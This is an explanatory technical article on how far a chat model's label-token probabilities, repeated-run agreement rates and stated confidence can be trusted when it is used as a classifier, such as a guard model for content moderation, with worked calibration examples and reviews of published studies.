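# Whether a chat model's probabilities can be trusted for classification: label-token probabilities, reasoning and stated confidence

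## What numbers can a chat model give for a classification, and what could they mean?

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It produces only text, but people can use it for classification by giving it an item and a short list of labels, then taking the label it writes as the decision. The item may be a message that could be harmful, an exam answer that could be wrong, or a patient's notes that could point to sepsis. Companies build some models only for classification. Guard models, for example, screen the messages going into a chatbot and the replies coming out. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them. Most guard models first give a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and name a category of harm only when the verdict is "unsafe".

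A moderator who sees only the word "unsafe" cannot tell a clear case from a borderline one, so people attach a number to it. Three numbers are common. The *label probability* is the probability the model assigns to the word that states its decision. The *agreement rate* is the share of repeated runs that return the most common label. The *stated confidence* is a percentage (or a phrase such as "fairly sure") that the model writes when asked; many papers call it verbalised confidence. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) divides the methods in the same way, as does *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of 27 methods for medical consultation.

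All three numbers look like percentages, but how far each can be read as the chance that the label is right depends on where it comes from.

### From a message to a label probability

Suppose the operator of a neighbourhood forum wants to screen its posts for threats. The operator gives a chat model a one-line policy (no threats against people or their property) and a post that reads "Park in my spot again and your car won't be leaving on four wheels", and asks for one word, "safe" or "unsafe". The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) work similarly. They take a policy and a piece of content, and return a verdict along with the reasoning that led to it.

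Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that every model of this kind only continues a sequence of tokens. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, from a very large body of text. A *chat model* is a base model trained further on conversations and instructions. The *chat template* is the set of markers that divides the prompt into user and assistant turns. It differs between models, even some that share a base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. The last marker usually opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering.

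Many current models can also write out their working in plain text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. The models in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) answer with a single token when reasoning is off and generate many tokens first when it is on. The forum's operator has switched reasoning off, so the verdict should be the first thing the model writes. The probability at that position is a *direct* label probability. After a reasoning trace, the same word would have a different probability that depends on what the trace contained.

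At the position where the verdict is due, the model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $L(y;x)$ is the logit of token $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $V$ is the vocabulary, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{L(y;x)}}{\sum_{z \in V} e^{L(z;x)}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive and the division makes them sum to one. Here are invented logits for the parking post, on the simplifying assumption that the other tokens contribute nothing:

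| Token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 6.0 | 403.4 | 0.801 | −0.22 |
| safe | 4.5 | 90.0 | 0.179 | −1.72 |
| Unsafe | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.015 | −4.22 |
| This | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.005 | −5.22 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to every logit would not change them. The logit for "unsafe" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "safe", which makes "unsafe" $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times as likely. The last column gives the natural logarithm of each probability, called the *log-probability* or logprob. APIs usually return logprobs, and raising $e$ to the power of a logprob gives the probability.

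OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) shows the procedure on news headlines. The prompt tells GPT-4o mini to answer with only one of four categories, and the code reads the log-probabilities at the first token of the reply. For "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut", the token "Art" had a log-probability of −0.028, which is 97.23%, and "Sports" had −4.278, which is 1.39%. OpenAI suggests tagging an article automatically when the probability is above some threshold and sending the rest to a person.

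For another headline, about a smartphone, "Technology" got practically 100%, and the runner-up, at a log-probability of −18.75, was a different token that also printed as "Technology". A label can have several spellings in the vocabulary, with or without a capital letter or a leading space, and its probability is split between them. The split was harmless for that headline but may not be for others. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) therefore adds up the probabilities of each word's common spellings before comparing options. For the parking post, adding the probabilities of "Unsafe" and "unsafe" gives 0.816.

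The total on all acceptable label tokens is the *label mass*, here 0.995. The remainder sits on "This", the opening of a reply in prose. It is common to discard the remainder and rescale what is left, and Liu and colleagues do so for guard models. With the spellings added up, the rescaled score for the post is

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})} = \frac{0.816}{0.995} \approx 0.82$$

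Rescaling changes the label probabilities very little when they sum to 0.995. But the same formula can return 0.82 when they sum to only 0.02, and a reader who sees only the rescaled figure can't tell that the sum was so low.

A label probability therefore depends on several choices made by whoever reads it. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, had models answer A or B to questions about people in US census data. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because models tend to favour options in certain positions. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, searched replies that could run to several words for the first "A.", "B." and so on, and used the probability of that letter. If the search found no answer, they recorded a score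 of zero and counted the reply as wrong.

The API also limits which labels get a number. According to OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, it returns log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position, so a label outside the top 20 has none. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which used ratings from 0 to 5, gave any missing digit the smallest log-probability on the list. This slightly overstates how likely the digit was.

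### Repeated runs and stated percentages

So far the model has produced a distribution and no verdict. To get a verdict, the software draws a token from the distribution, usually after adjusting it with a setting called temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the adjusted formula, in which every logit $z_i$ is divided by the temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

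The probability of the token "unsafe" stays at 0.801 at $T=1$, rises to 0.952 at $T=0.5$ and falls to 0.592 at $T=2$. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the software always picks the most likely token.

If the model answers at once, fifty runs on the parking post at temperature 1 should produce about 41 verdicts of "unsafe", give or take three. The forum's operator can use this count as a noisy estimate of the label probability, which is useful mainly where the interface withholds log-probabilities. At temperature zero, all fifty runs should agree, so the agreement rate is 100% even though the label probability is the same. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret if the temperature is unknown. Repeated runs also cost more than they used to, because OpenAI's newer models reject the parameter that once returned several replies to one request, so fifty runs mean fifty requests.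 If the model reasons before answering, repetition provides new information, since each run writes a different trace and may reach a different verdict.

To get a stated confidence, the operator asks the model to give its verdict and then say how sure it is, from 0 to 100. The model might write "unsafe, 90". The 90 is generated text with its own token probability, and the softmax doesn't tie it to the 0.82. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that token probabilities are the only confidence signal built into a language model, whereas someone must ask for a stated one. They add that either can be accurate while the other is poor. People who read a chatbot's replies see only the text, so the stated figure is usually the only one they have.

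### Three things "80%" could mean

In its guide to log-probabilities, OpenAI gives a model an article on the mathematician Ada Lovelace and asks whether the article contains enough information to answer certain questions. The article only partly covers one question, about the concepts Lovelace developed with Charles Babbage, but the model answers "True" with a probability of 99.59%. OpenAI warns that such a figure reflects how certain the classification is and is not evidence that it is correct.

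One thing people want from an 80% is that it match a frequency: of all the verdicts scored 80%, 80% should turn out right. This is *calibration*, and formally it requires, for every score $p$ that occurs,

$$P(\text{label is right} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

Calibration is a property of a set of cases, so no single post can show that 80% was the correct figure. A score that is calibrated on one forum's posts may be badly calibrated on another's.

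A weaker requirement is that the score rank right verdicts above wrong ones. A moderator with time to check fifty posts a day needs to know which to check first, and scores can order the posts well even when they are inaccurate as probabilities. Plaut and colleagues give the simplified example of a model that scores 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. The ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.85 would catch every mistake. But the numbers are badly wrong as frequencies, since the verdicts scored 0.8 are never right.

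Conversely, a score can be calibrated but give a moderator no help in choosing which posts to open. If 5% of a forum's posts are unsafe, a program that ignores the text and gives every post a 5% chance of being unsafe is calibrated. Cruz and colleagues note that, by definition, any constant score equal to the base rate (the overall share of positive cases) is calibrated.

The number may also describe the model's behaviour. In that case, 80% means that about eighty of a hundred replies to the same request will carry this label. A direct label probability at temperature 1 meets this standard automatically, because the software draws the label from that distribution. But it can still fail the other two. A broken classifier might give "unsafe" a probability of 0.99 on every post in the same forum. That score closely matches how often the classifier answers "unsafe", but 95% of those verdicts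 are wrong, and good and bad posts get the same score. A stated confidence can fail this standard and still be a fair estimate of the chance that the label is right. For example, a model may write "unsafe, 70%" in every one of a hundred runs and be right about 70% of the time when it states that confidence.

Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that we should not expect a predictor to choose an answer as often as that answer is right. Their main example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who wants to predict as many tosses correctly as possible should say "heads" every time, so an ideal predictor gives "heads" a probability of 1 and is right 60% of the time. The same holds for moderation if reviewers would find 60% of posts worded like the one about the parking spot to be real threats. On this view, researchers who find that a chat model's token probabilities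 exceed its accuracy have compared two quantities that need not match, and the sound way to get the probability of an event is to have the model write it down.

This is a persuasive account of what training is likely to produce, and it is relevant to why chat training pushes label probabilities towards 0 and 1. The forum's operator can still test calibration by counting whether verdicts scored 80% are right 80% of the time, whatever the score was "supposed" to be. The same test works on percentages that the model writes out.

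### Counting it

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of right verdicts there, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take ten invented verdicts, with the confidence in whichever label the model gave:

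| Post | Confidence | Verdict right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes |
| 2 | 0.98 | yes |
| 3 | 0.97 | no |
| 4 | 0.94 | yes |
| 5 | 0.88 | yes |
| 6 | 0.86 | yes |
| 7 | 0.84 | no |
| 8 | 0.66 | yes |
| 9 | 0.64 | no |
| 10 | 0.56 | yes |

With ten bins of width 0.1, four contain something:

| Bin | Posts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
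| 0.9–1.0 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.088 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.058 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.044 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.22, which is high. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a recent guard model that predicts a verdict token, and 0.088 for the paper's own model, which scores how well each label explains the text.

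The ECE also depends on the bins. With two bins, split at 0.5, all ten posts fall in the upper one, where the average confidence is 0.832 and 70% are right. The ECE drops to 0.132 because the underconfident post 10, which alone supplied a fifth of the first ECE, now cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. On samples this small, the ECE is mostly useful for learning how to calculate it.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

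$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The ten verdicts score 0.240, and well over a third of that comes from post 3, where the model was wrong at 0.97 confidence. Using the model's overall accuracy, 0.70, as the confidence for every post would have scored 0.210, so by this measure the operator would have done better to ignore the model's own confidences. The flat score would also bring the ECE to zero, even though it does not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense raise this as one of their objections to using ECE. The Brier score still rewards separation, and a forecaster can minimise the score on average only by giving the true probabilities.

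For ranking, the standard measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\bigl(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the score, $x^+$ a right verdict and $x^-$ a wrong one. Seven right and three wrong verdicts make 21 pairs, and the right verdict scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 0.62, somewhat better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. These confidences had a worse Brier score than a constant 0.70, but they carry a little information about which verdicts to check. The model that gives 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong has an AUROC of 1, but if it is right six times in ten, its ECE is 0.38. Any adjustment that keeps the order of the scores leaves AUROC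 unchanged, however much it changes calibration.

Published figures also don't show which probability was scored. In the ten-post table, the score is the model's confidence in its chosen label, and a positive case is a right verdict. Cruz and colleagues instead score the probability of one fixed outcome. For the forum, that outcome would be "unsafe", so a post at 0.1 is one the model confidently calls safe. AUROC then measures whether unsafe posts score above safe ones, not whether right verdicts score above wrong ones, so the two values are not comparable.

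Measuring calibration takes only a score and a right-or-wrong mark for each item. Most benchmarks already record both, but developers seldom publish the result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. The forum's operator would therefore have to label a few hundred posts by hand and compare the model's scores with how often it was right.

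## Does the first token's probability show what a model that prefers prose would decide?

The first token's probability shows the model's decision only when the model would start its reply with that decision. That was true of the parking post, where the labels had a total probability of 0.995, so almost every reply would have begun with a verdict. But when someone asks a chat model to choose between options, it often opens with "Sure" or "Based on". The labels then have only a small share of the probability, and rescaling them to sum to 1 hides how small that share is.

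Suppose the forum's operator rewrites the prompt so that A means safe and B means unsafe, and forgets to ask for a bare letter. Here are invented probabilities for the first token, with an equally invented record of how the replies end:

| First token | Probability | Replies that choose A (safe) | Replies that choose B (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based | 0.90 | 20% | 80% |
| The | 0.06 | 20% | 80% |
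| A | 0.03 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0.01 | 0% | 100% |

Rescaling gives A a score of 0.03/0.04, so the operator would see "safe, 75%". To find how often the model actually chooses A, we have to add up all the ways a reply can get there:

$$P(\text{reply chooses A}) = \sum_t P(t)\,P(\text{A} \mid t) = 0.90 \times 0.2 + 0.06 \times 0.2 + 0.03 \approx 0.22$$

The model would call the post unsafe in about 78% of its full replies. The 75% figure is accurate for replies that begin with a letter, but only 4% of replies do.

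In practice the operator has only the first two columns, which limit the answer loosely. If every reply that opens with a letter also gives that letter as its final choice, the share choosing A is between $P(\text{A})$ and $1 - P(\text{B})$, or 3% and 99% here. The distance between the limits is one minus the label mass. For the original parking post, the limits on "unsafe" are 81.6% and 82.1%.

Even the 3% is doubtful evidence of a decision, because "A" is also an English word. A reply about the parking post could easily begin "A threat against someone's car breaks the policy" and go on to choose B. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem misinterpretation and gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". It uses the term misalignment for cases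 where the most likely first token is not a label.

A chat model's opening words can also be very predictable without indicating much about what follows. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the chat version of Gemma 4 31B put an average of 0.995 of its probability on one opening token when solving school maths problems. Forcing it to start with less likely tokens hardly changed its accuracy. The base model spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell when it started with less likely tokens.

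### First-token choices against written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's first-token choice differs from the choice in its written reply. They gave six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 survey questions on public issues, each with its options in ten orders. The first-token choice was the option letter with the highest log-probability. To get the written choice, they trained a classifier to read the full reply. The classifier agreed with human annotators 99% of the time.

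The option with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and in 13.3% for the largest (70 billion). Refusals caused many of the mismatches. The smallest model declined to answer about half the questions, but its first-token probabilities still ranked one option highest. Many other mismatches did not involve refusals.

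Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch between their first-token choices and their written answers for five of the six, but didn't remove it. Showing them a sample of the format increased it for most. The sample ended in "Answer: C", and when the prompt included it, the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

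Survey questions have no right answers, so they can't show which of the two choices is better. MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, can. These are the results from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, where the prompt asked for a single letter:

| Chat model | Choices differ | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
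| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Guessing would score 25%, so anyone who looked only at first tokens would conclude that Gemma-7B knew almost nothing. Most of its replies began with "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. The researchers also tried reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2, whose replies open with a space. This made the choices slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

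In the Mistral row, the two accuracies are almost equal, yet the first token and the written answer give different choices on one question in ten. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the first token predicts the written answer to a particular question.

Llama-2-7B also refused all 895 questions in the benchmark's moral scenarios section, so a first-token score for that section describes answers that users would not receive.

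### What has changed with newer models

These models are old now, and later ones follow a format better. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested eleven open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, on five classification tasks without reasoning. Within the Gemma 4 family, between 0.01% and 0.22% of free replies had no usable label. Across the nine models in the main comparison, free replies were right 72.4% of the time, and replies restricted to the permitted labels were right 72.3% of the time. As with Mistral, the averages could hide some disagreement on individual items, but they show nothing like Gemma-7B's 20-point gap.

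Results are much worse under other prompts. Cappelletti and colleagues measured how often the most likely first token in the whole vocabulary was a valid option letter on MMLU. It was valid on 85.9% of questions for Qwen-2-7B, 10.7% for Phi-4 and 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. But when Llama's probabilities were rescaled over the option letters alone, the most likely letter was still correct on 63.1% of questions, so the letters' probabilities can carry a good deal of information even when they are small.

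The first token's probability can also carry no information about the model's decision. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast whether a reader who had seen only a short note about a passage would answer an exam question correctly. The prompt quoted the exam question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The models then had to estimate how many of 100 such readers would be right, replying only with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. Three Qwen3 models nearly always began by answering the exam question instead. For the smallest of them, the median total probability of the five permitted numbers was about $3 \times 10^{-15}$.

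After rescaling, the forecasts looked ordinary, but their average AUROC was 0.493, no better than guessing. When the researchers deleted the instruction inside the quoted question, the three models stopped starting their replies with a letter. Content moderation always involves quoting other people's text, so I expect some posts ("reply YES if you agree") to cause the same problem, although this experiment did not cover moderation.

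### Spellings, synonyms and missing labels

Even when a model opens with its decision, researchers can misread the probability in several ways. For example, many test prompts end in "Answer:", and researchers disagree about whether the space that follows belongs to the prompt or to the letter. Llama 3.1 has different tokens for "D" and " D", so this choice affects which probability they should read.

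In *Mind the Gap*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. Reading the letter together with its space gave higher accuracy on MMLU for every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.9% and the ECE fell from 0.026 to 0.005. The largest gain was over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on a sentence-completion benchmark. Which model ranked first on MMLU also depended on the convention.

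Adding up the spellings of a label can't undo this effect, because the two conventions give the model different prompts.

Measuring a label's probability also requires deciding which tokens count as spellings of that label. In *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), models judged solutions to maths problems with YES or NO. A careless rule for "NO" matched 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including " November", but using an exact rule instead changed the AUROC by at most 0.0011. Keeping only the top 20 tokens, as a commercial interface would, changed it by less than 0.0001. Both changes were small because the verdict tokens held nearly all the probability. When a model that prefers prose gives "Based" 90% of the probability, a label can easily drop out of the top 20.

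Rescaling also discards synonyms of the labels. If the permitted labels are "joy" and "sadness" and the model's most likely word is "thrilling", the probability of "thrilling" is ignored. *The Silent Vote* (Badhe, Tiwari and Shah, 2026) instead took the 50 most likely tokens and credited each one's probability to the labels with similar embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model). On Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotions, this cut the ECE of a small Qwen3 model from 0.574 to about 0.07 and raised its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.763.

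The rise in AUROC suggests that pooling adds information as well as softening the scores. But the experiment covered only two models, both under 4 billion parameters. Pooling also doesn't help with a first token of "Based", which isn't a synonym of any label.

### Letters and positions

Models also favour some options regardless of content. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated two possible causes: a preference for a letter such as "A" and a preference for a place in the list. When they removed the letters and had models choose the option's text, the bias fell markedly, so they concluded that the letters were a main cause.

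Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, replaced the answer letters with rare symbols that have no natural order. The results were inconclusive, because the models' bias toward certain options persisted but changed unpredictably from model to model. Letter preferences also vary. Earlier work had found a preference for A, while *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid D.

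First-token scores seem especially sensitive to the order and labelling of options. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predict how particular people would answer political surveys. They varied the order of the options and whether the options had letters, then measured agreement between the versions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Among models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 for first-token choices and 0.76 when the same models wrote freely and then classified their own replies.

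The usual remedy is to average over several orders, as Cruz and colleagues did. With two options this works because each one gets a turn as A in first place and as B in second, so nobody needs to know whether the letter or the place is to blame. The method of averaging does matter, however. Suppose the content of a post gives "unsafe" log-odds of 1, which is a probability of 73%, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 2. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability for, divided by the probability against.) "Unsafe" then scores 95% when listed first and 27% when listed second:

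$$\frac{0.95 + 0.27}{2} = 0.61, \qquad \frac{3 + (-1)}{2} = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; 0.73$$

Averaging the probabilities pulls the score towards 50%, while averaging the log-odds recovers the original 73%. Real biases may not be a constant bonus, so averaging the log-odds isn't guaranteed to work either. Four options have 24 possible orders, so averaging over all of them takes a lot of compute. If the labels are words, reordering also doesn't remove a preference for the word "unsafe" itself.

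### Restricting the output to the labels

An operator can prevent prose replies with restricted decoding (most papers call it constrained decoding), in which software blocks every token that could not continue a permitted label, rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens, and repeats this at the next position. If each label is a single token, this gives the same probabilities as the rescaling formula. In the invented example, the software would write "A" in three replies out of four, and the operator would have no sign that the model had been about to write something else.

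*Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that the restriction cannot lower expected accuracy as long as the right answer is among the permitted outputs. The proof compares the model's chance of writing exactly the right output with and without the restriction. For the parking post, if B is right, the restriction raises that chance from 1% to 25%, as the theorem requires. But the model's full replies would have chosen B 78% of the time, and the proof counts them as wrong because they contain other words.

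Labels that span several tokens add another distortion. Suppose the permitted labels are "threatening" and "not threatening", and the model gives "threatening" a probability of 0.02 and "not" 0.08 as first tokens. After "not", it gives "threatening" only 0.10, because it would usually write "not enough context" instead. The complete labels therefore have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.008, which makes "threatening" 2.5 times as likely. But restricted decoding chooses "not" 80% of the time at the first step and can then only continue with "threatening", so it returns "not threatening" in 80% of replies.

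*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes this in general terms. Let $\alpha_t$ be the probability on permitted tokens at step $t$. Restricted decoding multiplies a label's original probability by

$$\frac{1}{\prod_t \alpha_t}$$

which favours labels that pass through steps where the model wanted to leave the list. *AdapTrack* (2025) sets a different target, in which any two permitted outputs keep the ratio they had in the unrestricted model. For classification this is easy to achieve, since the software can compute the probability of each complete label and rescale once at the end.

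The difference may rarely matter. Cook and Song scored labels both ways on tasks with up to 151 labels, and average accuracy was 72.3% either way, with AUROCs of 0.763 and 0.764. Replacing the labels with single letters reduced accuracy to 66.7%, although the AUROC barely changed, at 0.758. Letters are quick to score, but a model has to match each one to its meaning.

### Starting the reply for the model

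The operator can write the first words of the model's answer instead of forbidding prose. This is called prefilling. The software places a phrase such as "The correct option is:" just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues as if it had written the phrase itself.

Cappelletti and colleagues prefilled the opening of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MMLU questions, which raised the share of questions where its most likely first token was a valid letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. First-token accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, and a variant of expected calibration error fell from 0.206 to 0.129. Each of the eight models tested gained between 1.8 and 25.9 points of accuracy, averaged over 14 benchmarks. Asking for a bare letter in the prompt was less reliable and sometimes lowered accuracy.

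Some models respond less well. Phi-4 still put something other than a letter first on 59% of MMLU questions. In the survey experiment by Ahnert and colleagues, the opening "My answer is" raised agreement between versions of a question only from 0.27 to 0.32.

Prefilling also changes what the probability measures. If the model would normally open with "Based on" and then discuss the post, that discussion may lead it to B. Prefilling skips the discussion and may also skip a refusal. The resulting score is a valid direct label probability for when the model has to answer immediately, but the model may still choose a different label in its written replies.

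A high label mass doesn't guarantee a useful score, either. In the reading experiment, Guo and colleagues prefilled "Out of 100 such readers, about", which raised the median label mass of all three Qwen3 models above 0.999. The models' average AUROC improved from 0.493 to 0.615, but their average Brier score was 0.254, still slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%.

### What the label mass can reveal

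When the software has access to the whole distribution, reporting the label mass next to the rescaled score takes no extra work, and it would immediately expose the invented 75%. Guo and colleagues treat a median label mass below 0.5 as a warning. They also recommend checking the most likely token overall and what the model writes next, which would catch an "A" that begins a sentence.

A low mass is only a warning that the label probabilities may be useless, as their test of a popular software library shows. The library's default method gives a model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of "True". The prompt offers the choices as "(A) True" and "(B) False", so Qwen3 models tend to begin their reply with a letter or a bracket. "True" and "False" together had a median mass below $10^{-7}$. On 500 trivia questions, the probability of "True" alone had an AUROC of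 0.473. Rescaling it against "False" at the same position raised the AUROC to 0.860, even though the mass was just as low. The same kind of rescaling had produced useless forecasts in the reading experiment, and the two cases could be distinguished only by comparing the results with the right answers.

A high label mass can also mislead. Another prompt, for rating summaries from 1 to 5, ended without a space. Adding a space to the front of each rating raised one Qwen3 model's label mass from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five ratings then began with the same token, a space, so every summary got the same score.

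The forum's operator can avoid most of these problems by letting the model write its reply and taking the verdict from the text, as Wang and colleagues recommend. A small sample of full replies would also show how often the first-token choice differs from the written one. But a single written reply gives no probability, so an operator who wants one has to run the model several times on the same input.

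## Why are chat models' label probabilities usually too confident?

A base model learns by predicting text, and its predictions get worse if its probabilities consistently differ from the real frequencies. Chat training adds other goals, such as writing replies that people rate highly, and a model can often meet those goals better by becoming more certain than its accuracy justifies. Most comparisons of base and chat models show this overconfidence, but its size varies widely, and some studies found the opposite.

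### What overconfidence costs a base model

Developers train base models to minimise their average *cross-entropy loss* on the training text. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it as the next token. A token given 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one given 10% has a loss of 2.30.

Suppose the training text contains many similar passages, that "unsafe" comes next in 60% of them and "safe" in the rest, and that the model can't tell which is which. If it gives "unsafe" a probability of $c$ every time, its average loss is

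$$-0.6 \ln c - 0.4 \ln (1-c)$$

This comes to 0.673 at $c=0.6$, 0.696 at $c=0.7$ and 1.229 at $c=0.95$. The minimum is at $c=0.6$, so the model does best when its probability equals the true frequency.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from single tokens to whole answers, which a model can word in many ways. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its most likely answer has a probability of 70%, making every wording of that answer a little less likely in those cases would improve the model. A model that has already trained for a long time on cross-entropy loss shouldn't have such an easy improvement left.

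The rule amounts to multiplying the probability of the most likely answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescaling so that everything sums to one again. If the model's confidence is $c$ and its accuracy is $a$, the average loss changes by

$$\ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this expression is $c - a$, so a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss when confidence exceeds accuracy, and a small positive $\tau$ lowers it when accuracy exceeds confidence. When the two are equal, the loss is already at its minimum because the curve is convex. In the 70/60 example, the best choice is $\tau = -0.44$, which reduces the confidence to 60% and lowers the loss by 0.023.

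Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model's confidence in its most likely answers is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no reweighting of this kind, with $\tau$ chosen separately for each level of confidence, would reduce its loss on them. To conclude that a real model is calibrated, they also have to assume that training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and they have proved only weaker versions of this assumption.

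The reweighting is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer. A model that immediately answers with a one-token label can always do this, because its probability distribution over that token is the prediction. When a model reasons first, it often can't make this prediction, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect its calibration to suffer in that case.

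The argument also covers only questions that resemble the training text, so its proponents would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a test built from common human misconceptions. Even a small change to a question's format can hurt calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest base model Anthropic tested, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on exam questions with lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, and the model chose that option too rarely. A forum's own moderation policy may be just as unlike the training text, so an operator who switches to a base model still has to check its calibration.

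### Base and chat versions of the same models

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the chat model is then trained to produce replies that the second model scores highly. These chat models appeared very badly calibrated on questions where the base models had been well calibrated.

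Nakkiran and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They tested the models on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Each prompt included five examples in the desired style, which was a bare answer, a full sentence or, for the maths, a written solution. They sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, grouped the replies that meant the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They then checked whether that group's answer was right.

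Their measure is an agreement rate. When a model answers immediately, this rate estimates the label probability, so the same training should affect both in the same way.

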